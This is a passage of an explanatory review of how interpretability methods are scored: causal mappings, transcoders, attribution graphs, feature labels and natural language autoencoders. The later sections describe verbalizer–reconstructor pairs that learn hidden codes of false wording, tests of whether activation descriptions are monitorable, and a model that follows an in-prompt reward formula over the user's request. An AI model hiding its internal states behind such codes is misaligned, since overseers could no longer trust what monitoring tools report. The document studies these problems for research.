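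The carry example shows roughly how this is possible. Suppose the network never calculates a carry, but its activation is different for every sum. A sufficiently flexible mapping can identify the sum as 17+25 from the activation, calculate that the carry is 1, and output this as a "carry" coordinate. When the researcher changes that coordinate to 0, the mapping has to convert the new coordinates back into an activation, and it can produce one that happens to make the rest of the network output 32. The test then succeeds even though only the mapping calculated a carry.

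The most common reply is to limit the mapping. A rotation, as in DAS, can only redescribe the activation along new axes, so it has far less room to do its own calculation. This limit is justified if networks store the relevant information along straight directions, but they may not always do so, and a rotation would then miss a variable that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because there is no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be. A score based on a rotation is therefore evidence about the network only on the assumption that the network stores the variable along straight directions, and the report of the score should state that assumption.

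As a control, a researcher can also fit the same kind of mapping to a network with random weights. If it scores just as well there, the original score is weak evidence of what the trained network has learned. Testing on new prompts helps detect a mapping that has only memorised the old ones. Researchers can also check whether the score keeps rising as the mapping becomes more flexible. In the 2025 competition, one team added non-linear steps to DAS in two ways, one much more flexible than the other. On a task about the countries of cities, both raised Llama-3.1's average accuracy from 58% to 70%, so the extra flexibility didn't help there. For the carry, the team tried only the less flexible version, which scored 53%, about the same as plain DAS. Arad and colleagues still want more controls before anyone concludes that such mappings have found variables the model uses, because the mapping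 itself may have learned the variable.

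## Scoring a readable substitute model and the labels on its parts

A flexible mapping can do its own calculation and make a network seem to run an algorithm that it doesn't. Substitute models carry the same risk on a larger scale, because each is a separate network with up to millions of parts. An explanation built from those parts describes the substitute, so it applies to the original only as far as the two work alike, and only if researchers have labelled the parts correctly.

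### What the substitutes imitate

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation from a language model, converts it into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active, and rebuilds the activation from those few. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and a small number of active features. As Šekrst and Geld point out, training doesn't reward readability, so people have to check afterwards whether the features mean anything.

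A transcoder instead imitates a step of the calculation. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained wide, sparse networks to predict an MLP's output from its input. The 30-million-feature substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku is a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

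Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that researchers underestimated how much changed when they moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder only redescribes an activation, but a transcoder replaces a calculation, so it can produce the right output by a method the original model doesn't use.

Olah's example is a network that calculates the absolute value of each number in a list. A transcoder trained on varied lists learned nearly the same method as the network, with one feature for positive values and one for negative values at each position. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature for that list, which produced all three 1s at once. Training favored this because it needed one active feature instead of three, but the original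 network does not treat that list specially.

Suppose this feature adds $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ to each of the first three outputs. For the inputs (1, 1, 1), it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If the first input drops to 0.9, the original gives (0.9, 1, 1) but the feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Comparing outputs on the repeated list would show no error, but a small intervention exposes the difference.

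There are four common ways to score a substitute, and each of the later ones tests something that the earlier ones can miss.

### Reconstruction error

The simplest score compares the numbers that the substitute produces with the numbers it was supposed to imitate. If $y$ is the original activation or MLP output, $\hat y$ the substitute's version and $\bar y$ the average, the fraction of variance explained is

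$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\hat y\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\bar y\|^2}.$$

Many papers report the unexplained fraction, which is 1 minus the explained fraction. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the methods paper for the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports a normalised error of 21.7% for that model's substitute and about 11.5% for that of a small 18-layer research model.

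An average over layers can hide large differences between them. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained several cross-layer transcoders on the open model Qwen3-8B. For one with the same number of active features in every layer, the unexplained fraction averaged 28%, but it ranged from 5% to 12% in the first few layers and was over 40% in layers 15 to 19.

The formula also weights each part of the activation by its variance, regardless of how much the network uses it. Suppose an activation has two independent parts, with variances of 99 and 1, and the network's answer depends only on the second. A substitute that copies the first part perfectly and replaces the second with its average has an FVE of 0.99, even though it loses all the information the answer depends on.

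In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B and applied a trained linear correction to their output. This substitute had a much larger reconstruction error than a transcoder but disturbed the model's predictions less. Some of what transcoders reconstruct apparently does not affect the model's output.

### Loss recovered

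A more direct test is to splice the substitute into the model and see how well the model still predicts text. The usual measure of prediction is the loss, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers measure it for the intact model ($L_{\text{orig}}$), for the model with the substitute in place ($L_{\text{sub}}$), and for the model with that component set to zero ($L_{\text{zero}}$). Then

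$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{sub}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{orig}}}.$$

Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the original model, 2.3 with the substitute in place, and 12.0 with the component set to zero. The loss recovered is 9.7/10 = 97%. However, setting a whole component to zero often damages a model so badly that nearly any substitute scores well by comparison. If the baseline instead replaced the component with its average activation, giving a loss of 5.0, the same substitute would score 2.7/3 = 90%.

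An increase of 0.3 is also much larger than it looks, because loss falls slowly as models improve. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss is roughly proportional to training computation raised to the power −0.05, so a loss 15% higher corresponds to a model trained with about one-sixteenth of the computation ($1.15^{20}\approx 16$). In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) put a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4, and the loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computation.

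The average loss can rise very little even when one skill disappears completely. Suppose one token in a hundred is the answer to a sum. The substitute leaves the predictions for the other 99 unchanged but cuts the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.01, so the model can no longer add. The loss on that token rises by $\ln(0.9/0.01)\approx 4.5$, which raises the average by only 0.045. With the same baseline of 12.0, the loss recovered is still 99.5%.

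A percentage of loss recovered means little unless the report also gives the three losses used to calculate it and some results for individual skills. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) avoids the baseline by plotting the increase in loss, but that is still an average over all kinds of text.

### Agreement of outputs

The loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so a substitute could match the original's loss while making different mistakes. A stricter test compares the two models' outputs. The simplest version counts how often the two agree on the most likely next token.

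With a substitute in place of every MLP, Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model kept its original top choice on 50% of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a 2026 study of how models use stored information, reports 98.7% for the substitute of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The two numbers are hard to compare because Ameisen and colleagues deliberately left out easy cases, keeping only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, while *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* used 50 prompts for each stage of its own task. A substitute can agree with the original model on nearly every output and still use different circuits, so the 2026 study goes too far when it concludes from this close match that the quality of the substitute can't explain why certain circuits were missing at that size.

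Top choices are also a crude measure. Suppose the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the substitute gives 0.49 and 0.51. They disagree, though they are almost identical. If the original gives 0.6 and 0.4 and the substitute 0.9 and 0.1, they agree, though the substitute is far more confident. Many papers therefore also report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

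where $p_i$ are the original's probabilities and $q_i$ the substitute's. It is 0 for identical outputs. Here it is about 0.001 in the first case and 0.31 in the second.

### Agreement under intervention

Two mechanisms that match on ordinary inputs may still respond differently to an internal change. To test this, a researcher makes the same change in both models and compares the effects in later layers.

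Ameisen and colleagues did this with the 18-layer model. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew substantially over the following layers. Larger substitutes had lower reconstruction error and matched the original's top choice more often, but they agreed with the original no better under intervention and showed signs of doing slightly worse.

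The Jacobian allows a more general comparison. It lists the slope of every output with respect to every input, so it describes how a component responds to any very small change. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similarity of only about 0.3 between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original MLP's. Nearly all of this similarity came from features that closely copied a single neuron. The remaining features reached about 0.05 on their own.

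This is fairly strong evidence that many transcoder features don't correspond to steps in the original calculation, at least in the transcoders tested. But a perfect match between Jacobians may not be the right target. Olah expects neurons to serve several features at once. If they do, part of the Jacobian reflects features unrelated to the current input, and a good explanation should leave that part out. The test also covers only tiny changes, whereas researchers usually make large ones to confirm a mechanism. In the absolute-value example, adding a penalty for mismatched Jacobians during training removed the feature for the repeated list.

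### The Dallas graph

Since the substitutes don't match the original closely enough, Ameisen and colleagues correct them for each prompt separately. They copy the attention patterns from the original model's run, and at every layer and token position they add a correction that cancels the transcoder's error. These corrections guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the mechanisms are the same.

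An attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected model. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the corrections, called error nodes. Each arrow's weight measures how much one node directly contributes to another. Error nodes feed into the calculation, but nobody can interpret them, and nothing in the graph explains where they come from.

In the best-known example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". The model could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised the answer. Lindsey and colleagues grouped the features by hand and found evidence of both. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the name of some capital. The Texas and capital features together promote "Austin".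 The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly.

They then tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the capital-naming features, and the model named other state capitals instead. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

### Replacement and completeness

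Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through readable features and how much through error nodes. To calculate them, researchers take the absolute value of each arrow's weight, then scale the weights so that those entering each node add up to 1.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens without passing through an error node. The completeness score gives partial credit. For each node $v$, let $f_v$ be the share of its input that doesn't come from error nodes, and let $w_v$ be its influence on the output, with $w_v=1$ for the output itself. Then

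$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\sum_v w_v f_v}{\sum_v w_v}.$$

In an invented, much smaller version of the Dallas graph, the Texas feature gets 80% of its input from the token "Dallas" and 20% from an error node. The output "Austin" gets 50% from Texas, 30% directly from "Dallas" and 20% from an error node. The replacement score is $0.3+0.5\times0.8=0.70$. Both nodes have $f_v=0.8$, so completeness is 0.80.

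Now suppose the graph has two Texas features, one feeding the other, and each again gets 20% of its input from errors. Completeness is still 0.80, but the replacement score falls to $0.3+0.5\times0.8\times0.8=0.62$ because errors can enter at each extra step.

On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while a set of separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The difference in replacement is probably due in part to the shorter paths in cross-layer graphs, which averaged 2.3 in length against 3.7 on another prompt. Shorter paths are an improvement only if the original model also takes them.

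Scores also depend on the number of active features. The best transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues trained had 360 active features per token and averaged 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness over 100 prompts. The transcoder with the worst reconstruction had the second-highest replacement score, which they attribute to its having more active features, 452 per token. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that a graph built from all of a model's neurons has a replacement score of 1, but such a graph would be far too large to read.

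Neither score penalises a graph for omitting what the method never tries to explain. The method takes attention patterns straight from the original model, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph attributed the answer "B" to a feature active on the text after "(B)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step went through the attention patterns. A graph like this could still have a high completeness score. The scores also don't test whether the individual arrows are accurate. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) checks this separately with interventions.

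### Swapping Texas for California

If Claude 3.5 Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step, then replacing Texas with another state should change the capital it names. Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for a prompt about Oakland, which is in California. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

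The answer came from the original model, even though the features belong to the substitute. Šekrst and Geld argue that this makes the test somewhat independent, because the predicted effects would tend not to appear in the original's behaviour if the substitute had misrepresented the calculation. The swap is good evidence that the original model represents the state internally and that later layers use this representation to determine the capital.

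The swap is weaker evidence about the rest of the graph. Because it starts halfway along, it doesn't test whether the model got to Texas from Dallas, or how much of the normal answer comes from the shortcut. The earlier suppression experiment tests the step from Dallas to Texas, though not entirely fairly. The researchers hold the early layers at preset values while they make a change, so effects within those layers match the graph automatically. Only effects in later layers could have differed from the graph, which is why Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on the final output.

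To change an answer, the researchers also often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal activation instead of just switching them off. They usually tried several ranges of layers and kept the one with the largest effect. A successful intervention therefore shows that the features *can* control the output, but their normal contribution may be much smaller.

Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader check, which left less room for selecting examples. They ablated every feature in the graph for each of 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effect on later features and the influence that the graph assigned. Other groups have since built attribution graphs for open models and, according to Neuronpedia, a website for sharing interpretability results, reproduced many of the findings. Their tools also rely on transcoders, so any error from using transcoders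 could appear in all of them.

### Missing middle steps

Cross-layer transcoders are particularly weak on calculations like the Dallas one. Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, hand-built a tiny network to compute "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)". The first layer works out the parts of the two XORs, and a single neuron in the second layer combines them. They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs.

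The transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them recognised the four inputs for which the answer is "true" and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph of this transcoder would therefore show a single step, although the network computes the answer in two.

Lange and colleagues trace this to the training, which penalizes each active feature but adds almost no penalty when that feature also writes to later layers. Skipping the middle step therefore incurs a smaller penalty than representing it. They found signs of this in real models. In GPT-2 small, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders for separate layers, trained in the same way, used about equal numbers.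 In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the output came from the first two layers. That comparison is less controlled, because it used two ready-made substitutes that differ in more than their design.

A commenter on the original post objected that unfaithfulness matters only when it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on values it hadn't seen. Lange and colleagues replied that two methods of multiplying could give the same answer for every input and still be different methods. As with the competing explanations of XOR, the right standard depends on what the explanation is for.

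Cross-layer transcoders tend to leave out middle steps. This makes the Texas step in the Dallas graph more credible, because the bias can't explain why it appeared. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is less certain, since some of it may be real memorisation and some may be the transcoder skipping Texas. If a cross-layer graph shows no intermediate step, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't take one.

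### Scoring one-line labels

A graph is readable only because someone has given its features names such as "Texas", usually after looking at the texts that activate them most strongly.

*Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read some text with a neuron's activations and wrote a label. Then, given only the label and other text, it predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This method became known as simulation scoring. Just over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored 0.8 or more.

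Simulation requires a prediction for every token, which takes a lot of compute for millions of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used detection scoring, which needs less. A language model gets the label and a set of passages, and only has to pick out the passages that activate the feature.

With either method, the result depends on which texts are in the test. Ameisen and colleagues report that they mislabeled one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku after looking at example texts. They thought it represented a sum ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, so every text that activated it also fitted the wrong label.

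Suppose such a feature is active exactly when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, ten have a sum that ends in 5, but the feature is active for only two of those ten, 6+9 and 9+6.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| "Sum ends in 5" applies | 2 | 8 |
| "Sum ends in 5" doesn't apply | 0 | 90 |

Recall is the share of cases with the feature active that the label covers, which is 2/2 = 1. Precision is the share of cases the label covers that have the feature active, which is 2/10 = 0.2. The F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, is 0.33. The narrower label "6+9, in that order" has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

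A test that used only activating texts would give "sum ends in 5" a perfect score. Adding inactive texts helps, but the proportion matters. In a test with 50 active and 50 inactive texts, the label would wrongly cover only about 4 of the inactive ones, and precision would appear to be 50/54 = 0.93. Accuracy is also misleading, because this label is right in 92 of the 100 pairs, while a label that meant "never active" would be right in 98.

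In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treat a label as a claim that the neuron is active on all the texts the label describes and no others. They tested the labels GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL against this standard, and also intervened on the neurons to see whether they affected how the model handled the named concept. Even the highest-scoring labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no such effect.

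Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scores themselves in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They started with a label that fitted a neuron, then either randomly removed some of the cases the label covered or added random extra ones. A sound score should fall after either change, but many popular scores don't. Recall can't fall when a label becomes too broad, and precision hardly changes when it becomes too narrow. F1 and correlation, measured on a representative sample of text, were among the few that passed.

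Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same problem with 1,500 two-word phrases. For each phrase, they chose the neuron that best separated texts with the phrase from texts without it. The chosen neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, where AUC is the chance that a random text with the phrase activates the neuron more than a random text without it. Yet the text that activated the chosen neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, the top text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases. When a phrase is rare, a neuron can respond to it more strongly than to nearly all other text, and most of the texts that strongly activate the neuron can still lack the phrase.

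Testing only on strong activations also makes the results look too good. In another of their tests, neurons were about as easy to tell apart as transcoder features when the examples came from the strongest activations, but noticeably harder when the examples covered the full range. A fair test therefore needs weakly activating text as well as text that doesn't activate the feature at all.

### Random networks and random starts

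Networks with random weights are a useful control here too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with randomised weights. In many settings, the label scores and reconstruction scores were similar for both.

The labels on the random networks could still be accurate, because even a random network turns the same token into much the same activation each time. But a label such as "the word *and*" describes the input text rather than anything the network learned to do. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores don't show that an autoencoder has found features the model computes with. They recommend running the random control routinely and measuring how abstract the features are. A random network would be unlikely to produce, for example, a feature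 labelled "Texas" that is active when the prompt mentions only Dallas.

Another control trains substitutes for the same model from different random starting values and compares them, as Regnault compared thermometers of the same type. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B. When each transcoder had about 32,000 features, about 30% of them had a close match in the other, but with a million features, only about 2% (22,000) did. About half or more of the matching features were copies of single neurons. In one type of transcoder, many of the unmatched features had stayed close to their random starting values, which suggests that training had done little to fit them to the model.

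### Results on practical tasks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* that sparse autoencoders had done badly on a practical task and that the team would give them lower priority. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including messages of a kind not seen in training. A probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar messages. A classifier that used a small set of autoencoder features did well on familiar messages but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

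In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result on a wider range of tasks. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that the autoencoders did not outperform ordinary logistic regression on 113 classification tasks.

These tests measure usefulness, but they also provide evidence about faithfulness. If a detector works reliably on the original activations but not on the features, the features have lost or scattered information that the model has. The training data may be partly responsible, since the gap narrowed by about half when the DeepMind team trained autoencoders on chat conversations.

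*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) is a response to the negative results. An autoencoder can find concepts that nobody thought to test for, because training it doesn't require knowing what to look for or having labelled examples, as training a probe does. The DeepMind team still saw some value in this kind of exploration, and Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of substitutes, later in 2025.

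A 2026 comparison with neurons narrowed the case for substitute models. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, across eight transcoders, the model's own neurons did at least as well on the classification tasks. The transcoders' clearest advantage was with specific concepts, such as two-word phrases. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer were involved, and each also responds to unrelated things. The transcoder combined two to four neurons at a time into features that responded only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model itself represents such features.

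## Scoring a text description of an internal state

Someone has to label a substitute model's features before anyone can read them, and the labels are often wrong. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't use features. It turns an activation directly into a few snippets of English, then reconstructs the activation from the English alone. Researchers can easily calculate the reconstruction error because they have the original activation. It is much less clear whether a small error means the English is true, and much of the research since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026 has addressed that question.

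### From activation to text and back

An NLA uses three copies of one language model. The target is the copy whose activations researchers want to understand, and its weights stay fixed. The verbalizer writes the descriptions. Researchers prompt it to explain a vector, and they replace the numbers that would normally represent one token of the prompt with a rescaled activation from the target. The verbalizer then generates text as usual, producing four or five snippets that total under 500 tokens.

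The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, which for the Claude models was two-thirds of the way through. It reads the description but has no access to the text that the target was reading. A simple trained formula then converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

At first, the verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never processed an activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start. The researchers cut texts off at random points and record the target's activation at the last token. They give the same texts to Claude Opus 4.5 and ask which four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from Claude's answer. At this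 stage, the descriptions imitate Claude's guesses about the target, which are based only on the text.

Reinforcement learning follows, without Claude's guesses. For each activation $h$, the verbalizer writes several descriptions. The reconstructor turns each description $z$ into an estimate $\hat h(z)$, and the basic reward is

$$r=-\|h-\hat h(z)\|^2.$$

Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like those that received above-average rewards, and it improves the reconstructor's estimates from the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to what it was after the warm start.

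The reported score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), as for substitute models. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from their mean, and the rebuilt activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.15 from the originals, then FVE is $1-0.15/0.50=0.70$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically got an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

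### What the reward leaves out

The reward doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out. The verbalizer could get a high reward by writing in a private code or by copying the target's input text. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while FVE rose. The finished verbalizers sometimes quote a sentence from the input text, but they can't copy all of it because the training texts are longer than the descriptions.

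The reward can also miss a true and informative statement. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The reconstructor's smallest possible average error is $2-2\|\mu\|$, where $\mu$ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. With no description, the four directions average to zero, so the error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out half of the directions, but right and left also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the description gets no reward.

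Lek and colleagues instead propose rewarding a description for helping to recover the activation from a noisy copy. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the description "horizontal" shows that the original pointed right. On three open models, this reward kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

### Tasks with a known answer

Since the reward guarantees so little, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five tasks where they could anticipate what an activation contained. One task used a series of about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with one option marked by a black square. The square marked either the right answer every time or a wrong answer every time, and a grader had to work out which from the descriptions. Scores on the five tasks rose with FVE for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly.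 For example, Opus 4.6's accuracy at classifying texts rose from 83% to 86%.

A description could do well on such tasks by conveying only the general topic. Lek and colleagues tested for this by comparing each description with the description of a very similar text that had a different answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The right description raised the probability a judge gave to the correct answer by more than the wrong one did, so the descriptions do contain information specific to the activation. This advantage roughly doubled in the first few hundred training steps.

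Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model would probably do well on their tasks by reading only the original text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, therefore looked for information that is in a model's activations but not in its answers. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a piece of prose and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 question wordings, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text did contain the clues, but Qwen could not report what it had picked up from them.

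The same tests show that descriptions can get worse while the reconstruction score rises. Performance on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tasks improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about the period of the prose and less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem that Qwen had just solved.

Bazzani and Mossing also used the black squares to test whether a description shows what caused an answer. They marked the right option in 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. The mark had influenced Qwen if it chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, and had not if it gave the same wrong answer either way. A judge had to use the description at the last square to decide which had happened. Neither training beyond the first 100 steps nor a better training recipe improved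 the judge's score. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done otherwise. They cite a related result, in which NLAs and several other methods were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

### Hidden codes

If the descriptions relied on a private code, rewording them should break it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the snippets, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions or condensing a description to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but those edits also remove information.

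These tests can detect codes that depend on exact words or their order, but they could easily miss a code made of false statements, because translation preserves a false statement's meaning. Suppose the verbalizer always writes "mirror" when the text mentions a lamp, and the reconstructor learns to treat "mirror" as meaning "lamp". The pair would score well even though the description would mislead any other reader.

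*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found codes like this in small networks that read stories built from a template, so every fact was known. In all five runs of ordinary training, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. When Dingeto replaced it with a reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output, the share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements still affected it.

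Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, similarly swapped the reconstructors of the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. In the test, the reconstructor helps to pick out the true account of a conversation. Gemma's reconstructor did about as well with Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own did, which is evidence that those descriptions don't rely, for this task, on a code that only Qwen's reconstructor can read. With Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor did better than Qwen's by 12 percentage points when the true account was in its original wording but worse when it was paraphrased, a reversal that nobody has yet explained.

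### True and false claims

Many claims in a description are about the text the model was reading, so anyone can check them against that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and judge such claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's internal states. Haiku judged about 64% of the claims about themes to be true, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about other details. The false claims were usually on topic. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

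They then deleted single claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both patterns were noisy, so the size of the change is only weak evidence about any one claim.

Dingeto instead took descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and replaced their claims with false alternatives. The original descriptions scored 0.84 for reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims noticeably affected the reconstruction when changed. This is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control, a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, an NLA can score well even when falsifying nearly any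 of its specific claims would barely change the score. This may be partly because the details aren't in the activation at all. Simple classifiers trained on the activations recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general meaning.

Recurrence is a more practical check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims which recurred across tokens were more likely to be true. This check reduces random invention, but all ten descriptions come from the same verbalizer, and neighbouring activations share much of their context, so a systematic error, such as mistaking one dynasty for another, could appear in all ten.

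Researchers disagree about how training affects the accuracy of an NLA's claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that their index of problems rose with FVE (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96), but the index gave equal weight to unsupported claims and bad writing. They also examined the four NLAs Anthropic had released for open models and found that the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. Differences in models and judges may explain some of the disagreement, but no group found that training for better reconstruction made a normally trained NLA's claims more accurate.

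Directly rewarding accuracy helps, but it can also make descriptions vague. When Bazzani and Mossing added such a reward throughout training, the verbalizer avoided mistakes by giving less detail. For a notice about a Korean-language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the reward wrote "likely university setting". When they used the reward only in a short final phase, it cut false claims with much less loss of detail.

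### Editing a description to change the output

Claims about what a model is planning or representing can't be checked against the text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some of them by intervention. They had Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then rebuilt an activation from each of the original and edited descriptions, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activation at that point.

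With a strong enough push, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. The method worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

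A weakness of this experiment is that an edit that mentions mice repeatedly may simply make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while a formula in the prompt rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and the resulting push produced more odd answers than a random push did. However, small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

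Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the push has the same effect as adding "even numbers are penalized" to the prompt. On this reading, the state influences the choice, but it could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs rather than a belief. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because all three would respond to the push in the same direction.

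### Suspicion of being tested

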